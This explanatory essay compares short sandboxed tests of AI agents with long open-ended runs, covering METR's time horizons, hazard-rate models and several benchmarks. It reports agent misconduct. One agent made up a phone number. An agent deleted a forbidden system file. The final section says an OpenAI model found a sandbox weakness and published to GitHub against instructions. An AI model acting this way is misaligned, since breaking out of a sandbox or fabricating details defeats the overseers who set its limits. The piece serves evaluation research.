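# Short sandboxed tests and long open-ended runs in AI evaluation

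## What counts as a short bounded test and a long open-ended run

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and then chooses again. To predict how an agent will behave, companies and outside evaluators mostly give it short tasks in a sealed environment and count the successes. A smaller group of researchers gives agents broad goals, lets them run for days or weeks, and reads the records afterwards. Critics of short tests argue that an hour-long test can't reveal failures that take longer to develop, while critics of long runs argue that too much happens at once to tell what caused a given failure.

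A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop in which it acts. State is everything that carries over from one step to the next, including the text in front of the model, the notes and files it has saved, the money it has spent, and what other people think of it. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. Much of the dispute is about how much state an evaluation lets an agent build up and when the evaluator discards it.

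### One test and one run

A short bounded test has a fixed task, a fixed end and a score. It runs for minutes or hours, and the evaluator resets everything afterwards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs many such tests and describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A typical task involves programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and comes with full instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR's staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently, for about a thousand runs in all.

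In each run, the agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed environment whose contents the evaluator controls. It stops when it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A program scores the result. Language models and keyword searches then pick out runs that look like reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work, and human reviewers check those runs and correct the scores. The runs alone should take about a day, but with repairs and reviews the evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Each run starts in a fresh environment, so nothing carries over from earlier runs, including any damage the agent did.

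A long open-ended run has no such reset and no single correct result. Agents pursue broad goals for days or weeks in a world where the effects of their actions persist. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that comes close to this. The researchers told an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were interested in the steps around the code: signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and taking the app through review. The agent worked on the live platform, and the researchers could step in if it met an obstacle unrelated to the ability they were testing. They did so once, when the agent lost track of where it had stored certain credentials.

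The agent succeeded in getting the app listed in the App Store, and a pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that. When the team later analysed the logs, they found that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review process and had changed its own way of working, unprompted, to use fewer tokens.

The App Store run had a defined point of completion, as an ordinary test does, but Project Vend did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs began the project in June 2025 by letting an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The agent's performance could be checked in the shop's accounts, but not against a correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues report in the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the agent lost nearly all its revenue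 through poor planning, hallucination and excessive discounts.

### Three meanings of horizon

People who call a task "long-horizon" may mean the time a skilled person would need for it, the number of actions the agent takes, or the elapsed time. These measures differed in the App Store run. The agent used $25 worth of tokens to build and submit a simple app, which is modest work for a skilled person. It then waited for Apple's review, and checking whether the review had finished accounted for 97.5% of the run's total cost of about $1,000. The run was therefore short in skilled-human time, but its elapsed time was as long as Apple's review. Judging by the bill, most of the agent's actions were probably repetitions of the same check.

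In METR's tests, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent may finish a task that takes a skilled person two hours in a fraction of that time. But an agent can also run for a long time and make little progress. When Anthropic set Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play the video game *Pokémon Red* in 2025, it stayed stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours.

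### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

The best-known figure in this field uses skilled-human time only. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. To find it METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable time and relies on an expert's estimate. For each agent it then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

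p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β = 1.

METR rejects the idea that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for two hours. Nor does it mean the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could share them out. A long task in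 METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The curve can give a precise estimate of h only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. In July 2025, the tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 (METR, 2026), but within weeks that suite was also running short of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, making it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The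 interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect when the suite has too few tasks that the model fails. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. This ceiling comes from the suite, so it doesn't show where the agents' abilities stop.

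METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one human working week. That figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as rough.

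The growth rate of time horizons looks more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

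OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures tasks by how long they would take a person, but its results are very different from METR's. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The corresponding task length on METR's suite is a working week, about ten times as long. Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI estimates hours and success, but the tasks surely matter too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR by quoting its own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work: a program must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require an agent to economise on a scarce resource. A 16-hour task of this kind would take a skilled person a long time, but it is otherwise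 a bounded test.

### Five dimensions and a gradient

Kapoor and colleagues therefore classify evaluations by more than length. They call the far end of the range open-world evaluation, in which researchers judge performance on a long, messy, real-world task by closely studying a few runs.

| Dimension | Towards an ordinary benchmark | Towards an open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
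| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks of human effort, over many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a small set |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the environment | Also when the agent meets an obstacle incidental to the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score over many runs | Close analysis of the logs |

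Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation by its overall pattern across the rows, not by any single row. They count Claude's *Pokémon* run as an open-world evaluation although it took place in a sandbox. They also count an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, at a cost of about $20,000. Each was a single long task with some human intervention, and the researchers judged it by what the agents did along the way.

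An open-world evaluation and a long open-ended run are not quite the same, though most examples are both. The duration row refers to human effort, so a fast agent could finish an open-world evaluation in an afternoon. The last three rows describe what the evaluators do, so a three-week run is just as long and open-ended if they summarise it in one number.

The dimensions also yield a gradient of five levels. The first level is single questions with checkable answers, as in the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA. The second is open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench, which capture more nuance but still consist of one exchange or a few. At the third level, the model acts as an agent. In SWE-bench, for example, it repairs faults in software projects, and the evaluator records only whether the repair passes the tests. METR's time-horizon work is at the fourth level because METR also examines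 the logs to see how the model succeeded. The fifth level is open-world evaluations.

The way a task is scored can move it along this gradient. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand, so it is structured much like an open-world evaluation. But many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model, where the same tasks work much like an outcome-only benchmark.

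### Length and openness are separate

A SWE-bench task is short and sandboxed. Vending-Bench is also sandboxed, since it involves no real customers or suppliers, but it is long because an agent manages a vending-machine business through a simulated year. That year passes much faster than a real one, so the length comes from the number of actions and the state that builds up, and elapsed time contributes very little.

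A task can be both short and open, such as when an evaluator asks an agent to book one museum ticket on the live internet. The task takes minutes, but the site may have changed since the day before, it may show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps out automated visitors), and the agent ends up booking a real ticket. AI Village is open too, but it is long. In it, a group of agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue goals such as raising money for charity over many weeks.

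The separation matters for any claim about what long runs reveal. If agents fail in AI Village in a way they never fail on SWE-bench, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the cause is the weeks of running, the live internet or the other agents. Mixed cases help rule out some causes. Vending-Bench is simulated, so its failures cannot come from a website that changed overnight. A five-minute booking on a live site is too short for weeks of accumulated state to be the cause.

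Long agent runs began in sealed worlds. In 2023, *Generative Agents*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small video-game-style town, for two simulated days. Each agent kept a written record of what it observed, periodically drew broader conclusions from it, and planned its day accordingly. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party; the agents spread the word, and five of the twelve the host had invited came. In Project Sid, which the company Altera presented in 2024, groups of up to about a thousand agents in the game *Minecraft* took on different occupations and voted on tax rules. Both projects tested whether agents could behave like a society, more than whether anyone could safely employ them. From 2025 the runs became longer and several took place outside the sandbox, beginning with AI Village in April and Project Vend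 in June. In January 2026 Wilson Lin at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, ran hundreds of agents continuously for a week to build a web browser; they produced over a million lines of code and a browser that could display simple sites. In the third phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent named Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, with the job of making a profit and the power to hire people.

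## Why a short test can miss a failure that a long run shows

When an agent passes a short test, we learn that it did not fail under the conditions of that test. The case for long runs is that deployment creates conditions which short tests never create. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, make this case in their account of a simulated town that groups of agents inhabited for 15 days. They compare most agent evaluations to exams, and argue that behavioural drift and the influence of agents on one another appear only over time. Written out in steps, the argument is:

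Premise 1: Agents in deployment run for longer than agents under test.

Premise 2: Some failures occur only once an agent has built up a certain state, or only in the company of certain other agents.

Premise 3: Short tests end, and reset everything, before those conditions arise.

Conclusion: An agent that passes short tests may still fail in these ways once someone deploys it.

Few people dispute that deployments last longer than tests, but it is more contested whether failures depend on state that builds up during a run. A sceptic can argue that agents fail more often in long deployments because they have more chances to fail. If so, evaluators should run more tests, but they have no particular reason to run longer ones.

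One could also dispute whether short tests stop too soon, since an evaluator could test a late state by loading an agent with months of notes and messages and then watching it for ten minutes. But the evaluator has to know which state to build, and an unforeseen failure may depend on a state that nobody has thought of. The relevant conditions may also arise fairly early. Akkil and colleagues report that their simulated towns had visibly diverged within the first week, although a week is still far longer than most tests.

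Passing a short test doesn't rule out failures that appear only in a long run. Someone could accept this and still doubt that many such failures exist. How many there are, and how often they occur, are empirical questions.

### Exposure and dependence on state

The sceptic's position and the critic's position make different predictions, and some simple arithmetic brings this out. The hazard of a failure is the probability that it occurs at the next step, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose the hazard is the same at every action, and call it h. The agent avoids the failure at any one action with probability 1 − h. To get through n actions it has to do this n times in a row, which has probability (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n actions is therefore

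1 − (1 − h)^n

If h, the chance of failure on each action, is 1/10,000, a single run of 50 actions has about a 0.5% chance of showing the failure. One hundred such runs, or 5,000 actions, give the evaluator a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. Yet a deployment of a million actions should produce about 100 failures, assuming the agent continues after each one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the evaluator would need about 30,000 actions, or 600 runs.

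A short test without failures is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable over a long run. An agent that fails on average 6 times in every 10,000 actions would still complete a 5,000-action test without failing about one time in twenty. Over a million actions, the same agent would fail about 600 times.

If each action independently has the same probability h of failure, one hundred runs of 50 actions are as likely to all succeed as one run of 5,000 actions, because ((1 − h)^50)^100 = (1 − h)^5000. If anything, the short runs are preferable, since an evaluator can do them in parallel and spread them over different tasks.

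The hazard might instead be zero for the first 500 actions and 1/1,000 at every action after that, for example because the agent's early instructions drop out of its context at around the 500th action. A hundred 50-action runs could not show the failure, and adding more would not help, because each run would end 450 actions before the failure becomes possible. A single run of 5,000 actions would be exposed to the failure for 4,500 of them and would almost certainly show it. The table compares four ways of using the same 5,000 actions.

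| Test design | Chance of seeing the failure if hazard is always 1/10,000 | Chance if hazard is zero for 500 actions, then 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 50 actions | 39% | 0% |
| 10 runs of 500 actions | 39% | 0% |
| 5 runs of 1,000 actions | 39% | 92% |
| 1 run of 5,000 actions | 39% | 99% |

Other agents can have the same effect. A failure that requires a second agent can't occur in a test with only one, however long the test runs. Adding a second agent to a short test may be enough if the failure starts at once, but not if it depends on trust or on a habit that a group takes days to form.

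Greater exposure is a reason to run more tests, but longer tests are justified only if something builds up during the run, either in the agent's own state or among the agents around it.

The risk of failure per action could also fall during a run. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will often do so within the first few actions, and one that gets past them may be fairly safe. In that case, short tests would overstate the risk per action in a long deployment. The argument therefore depends a good deal on whether this risk rises or falls in real runs.

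### Ord's half-life model

The most direct way to find the direction is to record the step at which each failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does something like this for episodes of at most 20 steps. The event it tracks is an agent's first "claim", which ends the agent's episode, and it fits the model

logit(h_i(t)) = α_t + X_i·β

Here h_i(t) is agent i's hazard at step t, and X_i describes the experimental conditions. The important term is α_t, which takes a separate value at each step and so lets the hazard rise or fall. The calculation treats an agent that reaches step 20 without claiming as having lasted at least 20 steps. Researchers could apply the same method to a run of 5,000 steps if they had logged when failures occurred.

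Most published results contain only a pass or a fail for each task. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the hazard indirectly, from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford started this line of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a skilled person would need for the task. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

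S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. It is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. Ord's rationale is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

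The model makes a testable prediction. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives t/T = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be a little under a third of the 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. He also judged that his curve fitted the data for six agents roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. But he compared them by laying the curves over METR's charts, and said a formal statistical test was still needed.

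The wider data fit a constant hazard rate less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts about three times. The gap was wider for a later AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was just under five hours, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

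Taken at face value, this shortfall means that agents become less likely to fail at any given moment as a task goes on, rather than wearing out. If we hold the 50% point fixed, a shorter 80% horizon means that success drops quickly among short tasks and slowly among long ones, which is what a falling hazard would produce.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 and withdrew the constant hazard. What changed his mind was a Weibull curve fitted to METR's data. This is the standard next step up in complexity from his own model:

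S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long the agent tends to last, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Every model in the data had a k significantly below 1, most of them near 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 for a constant hazard. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value because the gap between its horizons was unusually wide. Its fitted k was close to those of the other agents, which puzzled him, and he suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

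If agents became less likely to fail as a task went on, short tests would cover the period when failure is most likely, and the case for long runs would be much weaker.

### Why METR's curve can't settle the direction

METR's data compare tasks that take people ten minutes with different tasks that take people a hundred, rather than following an agent through a single long task. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and pooling them can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

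Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a constant hazard of 5% per minute and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1% per minute. The average hazard starts at about 2.6%. After an hour, the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks and few of the easy ones, so almost all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks. Their average hazard is about 0.3%, lower by a factor of eight, although the hazard of each task stayed the same. METR's tasks probably do vary in this way, given how many of those near its horizon GPT-5 either always or never solved.

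Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculates how much the pooling conceals, which depends on β, the steepness of METR's curve. A collection of tasks that each have a Weibull shape k can reproduce the curve exactly whenever k is at least β, so the curve sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. When β is 1 or less, every task could have a constant hazard (k = 1). For an agent with a β of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply, and the curve would look the same.

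The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a quick check on β. If the ratio is below a quarter, β is below 1, and the hazard could fall, stay constant or rise within a run. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is about 0.09, so its short 80% horizon doesn't prove that the hazard falls or that it rises.

Zhao's proposed remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, and the 60-minute task is like the 30-minute one continued, then succeeding at the 30-minute task twice is as likely as succeeding at the 60-minute task once. If the hazard rises, succeeding at two 30-minute runs is more likely, because neither run enters the second half-hour, when the hazard is higher. Comparing how often pairs of short runs both succeed with how often single longer runs succeed therefore shows whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling.

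When Zhao applies the method to METR's published runs, no model has a 95% interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In METR's older suite, all five frontier models have intervals entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compares only runs from different batches so that a fault in one batch can't make the runs agree. The results for the newer suite are less clear. Only five of its ten frontier models allow this comparison between batches, and three of those five have intervals entirely on the rising side. When Zhao uses all pairs of runs but includes only tasks that METR timed with real people, none of the ten models has such an interval.

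These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the data. The main one is that a task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Without that assumption, the same data could arise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time does, with nothing changing within a run. Zhao acknowledges this and suggests distinguishing the two explanations by observing one task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting. Its negative result, that the pooled curve can't show whether the hazard rises or falls within a run, rests on classical results in survival analysis and seems safer than the evidence for a rising hazard, which is suggestive at best.

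Another possibility is that hazard rates don't explain why agents fail more often on long tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post written in reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. A model with horizon h then succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β equal to 1. On this account, long tasks are harder, and the explanation doesn't require a chain of steps at which the agent might fail. The post argues that this explains the data about as well as Ord's model. If it is right, we can learn from horizon curves how hard METR's long tasks are, but very little about what happens to an agent during a long run.

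### Is it length or difficulty?

Several groups have compared short and long tasks more directly. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a coding benchmark, found a striking drop in performance on long tasks. Its 48 tasks are built from the release histories of seven Python projects. An agent receives the code of one release and the notes for the next, and has to make all the changes the notes describe. The projects' own solutions changed 21 files on average. An average of 874 tests check the agent's work, and it gets credit only if every relevant test passes, including those that passed before it started.

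GPT-5 solves 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of single software issues, but only 21% of those in SWE-EVO. GPT-5.2 solves 73% and 23%. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, so its scores are uncertain (a score of 25% has a 95% interval from 15% to 39%), but chance does not explain a gap this large. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the GPT-5 figures as evidence that success on isolated issues does not show that an agent is capable of sustained planning.

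That may well be true, but compounding alone could produce the fall. If GPT-5.2 has a 73% chance of handling one issue, and a task bundles several independent issues that must all succeed, its chance of completing the task drops to 23% with between four and five issues. Many SWE-EVO tasks bundle more than that. The ones that no agent solved combine about 15 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) on average, while the easiest group combines fewer than two. The calculation is rough because a pull request here is not equivalent to a SWE-bench issue, but it shows that the score can fall this far even if the agent doesn't get worse during the task.

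The benchmark also limits agents to 100 iterations or model calls. Implementing a release takes a person a long time, but these runs contain few actions, so a failure that first becomes possible at the 500th action would never appear in them. Difficulty also contributes to failures. Over 60% of GPT-5's failures were labelled as not following the release notes correctly, and an agent can misread its instructions at the first step. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, assigned those labels, and Le and colleagues have not yet checked them against human judgement.

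The scaffold further complicates the comparison. GLM-4.7 solved 40% of the SWE-EVO tasks with one scaffold and 4% with another. The 40% is well above the 25% that the SWE-EVO abstract gives as the best result. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from another set-up, in which models had only a command line. Some of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks may therefore come from the scaffolds.

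A cleaner design keeps the type of task fixed and makes it longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* across four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. A simple task therefore still counts as short when an agent fails it after 50 actions.

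The study then lengthens tasks in two ways. In the operating-system and database tasks, it adds steps the agent cannot skip, such as checking a file's permissions. In the web and robot tasks, it joins several independent tasks into one. Each set of longer tasks also contains the shorter ones. The study covers more than 700 tasks and 3,100 recorded runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

In every domain, success held steady or declined gradually at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening for agents on websites, and later for those working with databases and operating systems. Robot tasks were the most fragile. In the paper's example, an agent that reliably moves one block fails completely when it has to carry out three steps in sequence.

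The shape of this decline matters more than its size. Suppose an agent succeeds at each subtask 80% of the time, regardless of what came before. Its chances of completing one, two, three, four and five subtasks in a row would be 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%, with each drop smaller than the last. If its success rate instead stayed level and then fell sharply, that would suggest the agent finds later subtasks harder in a long run than on their own.

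Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to showing a rising hazard, but it does not establish one. Wang and colleagues do not compare their main results with the product of the separate subtasks' success rates. They attribute the decline partly to small errors that compound across dependent steps, which a constant hazard would also produce. Lengthening a task can also make it harder, since an agent with three jobs has to keep them from interfering with one another.

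Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed runs offers some support for the idea that state matters. They sorted failures into seven types, using a language model whose labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40 runs. They consider three types to be mainly long-run failures: forgetting a constraint, letting an early error spread, and running out of memory. In one example, an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. This failure does seem to depend on what had accumulated during the run. However, the main text breaks failures down by domain and not by length, so it is hard to judge how quickly these types become more common as runs get longer.

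Still, most of these tasks are short compared with a deployment. If agents break down after a few linked subtasks, a moderately demanding short test can find the breakdown. So the study is better evidence for using harder short tests than for using runs that last weeks.

### The UltraHorizon experiments

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UltraHorizon*, a set of three artificial puzzles, to separate a task's length from its difficulty. Each puzzle puts an agent in a small world with hidden rules, which it has to discover by experiment and then describe. In Mystery Grid, the agent walks around a ten-by-ten grid marked with letters, and each letter changes the agent's score or energy in a fixed way. In the other two, the agent works out how a machine transforms sequences of letters or how an alien organism with three sets of genes passes on its traits. A standard run involves more than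 60 tool calls, and runs in the longest settings average over 400.

Agents scored well below human participants. To test whether task length explained the gap, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid from one to five and set no limit on how long the model GLM-4.5 could explore. Each correct rule earned 20 points, and the score was the percentage of available points earned. It fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.62% with five. They concluded that task length, rather than the difficulty of inferring any single rule, could be the main bottleneck.

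Most of that fall comes from dividing by the maximum. Multiplying each score by the number of rules gives the number of rules the agent found.

| Hidden rules | Score, as % of the maximum | Rules found per run | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 | 70 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 0.28 | 84 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 0.28 | 87 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.28 | 88 |

As the number of rules rose from two to five, the agent found the same number each time. It may have been able to find only one kind of rule, or it may have stopped looking once it had settled on one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The runs also didn't get much longer. Between three rules and five, the number of tool calls rose by 4% while the score fell by 40%, so this result doesn't measure how run length affects an agent.

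A second experiment in the same paper is more informative because it varies only how long the agent may explore each puzzle. Luo and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 budgets of 25 to 150 steps, with 32 runs at each setting. Larger budgets sometimes came with lower scores, even though an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. In Mystery Grid, the average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150, a difference small enough to be noise. In the genetics puzzle, the agent did best with the smallest budget, and its scores fell as the budget grew.

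The likely cause is the history the agent carries with it. The scaffold kept only the latest 200 messages, so a long run could lose its early observations while the agent still had a long history to reason over. Luo and colleagues tried clearing the history whenever it approached the model's limit, keeping only the original instructions and telling the agent to reread its notes. They report that longer budgets then helped more than they had before. The puzzles and the model were the same in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the improvement, but the change in what the agent carried forward probably does. This supports the premise that some failures depend on accumulated state, though only for one model on three artificial puzzles.

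## Persistence in pursuing goals and carrying state forward

An agent can be persistent in two senses. Goal persistence means continuing to pursue an objective after obstacles, refusals or delays. State persistence means that memories and consequences from earlier steps or sessions survive into later ones. In the *UltraHorizon* experiment, the agent did better when it carried less of its history forward. An agent can have either kind of persistence without the other. It might try six ways to install a broken program and then forget the whole session, or open last month's notes and stop when it meets an error.

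A long run needn't involve much persistence or require an agent to carry much state forward. METR's thousand one-hour maths problems would keep an agent busy for weeks, but it could give up on any of them and forget each one afterwards. Persistence can also appear early in a run, as when an agent starts looking for a way around a refusal in the first five minutes.

Goal persistence is often what makes an agent useful. Gemini 3 Pro set an early record on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, finishing with $5,478. Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* quotes the test's makers, who credit the model's habit of negotiating or looking for new suppliers until it got a reasonable price. An agent with too little persistence gives up early. Goodhart Labs, which is developing a benchmark for cheating, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do hard arithmetic without a calculator. In some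 runs, the tool for entering answers could also work as a calculator. The model rarely used it that way, but it stopped within three minutes in 12 of those 17 runs, compared with 6 of 19 runs without the shortcut. These figures come from HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a repost of another outlet's report. Chance alone would produce so large a difference about 4% of the time. The figures are weak evidence about the shortcut, but they do show a capable model stopping early.

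Carrying state forward saves an agent running a shop from asking every supplier for prices again each morning, but it also preserves the agent's mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined this with a task that needs no planning, in which models look up numbers and keep a running total. Models made more errors when their context already contained errors of their own, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Asking a model to check its work did not fully fix this. Showing Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, only its latest turns helped a good deal, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on anything much older.

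Because the steps in this task are all of the same kind, it shows a rising hazard more clearly than METR's data do. The effect may matter less for newer agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which uses a similar task, notes that self-conditioning disappeared when models reasoned before answering, and that it did not depend on model size. In the paper's own experiments, inserting blocks of text into the context damaged a model's running count far more than its handling of individual steps.

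State can also build up outside the model. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a business decision affects stock and cash long after the seller makes it. Clearing the agent's context would not bring back money it had already spent.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the best-documented case of goal persistence going wrong. OpenAI had designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

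One failure occurred while the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they met the same obstacle.

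OpenAI says the earlier models behaved well because they were less persistent and didn't find a weakness, which is different from respecting the limit. A test that records only whether an agent stays inside its sandbox would give the same result for an agent that accepts the boundary and one that can't yet get past it, so the result is a poor guide to how a more persistent successor will behave.

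An hour fits within a short bounded test, so this failure doesn't show that evaluators needed a run lasting days. They needed a test with two conflicting instructions, a flawed barrier, and enough time for the agent to keep trying. OpenAI's account is good evidence that its tests lacked a condition like these, and weaker evidence that they were too short.

The consequences lasted much longer than the hour, and an evaluator could not have undone them by resetting a sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The model had found the submission and built on its ideas.

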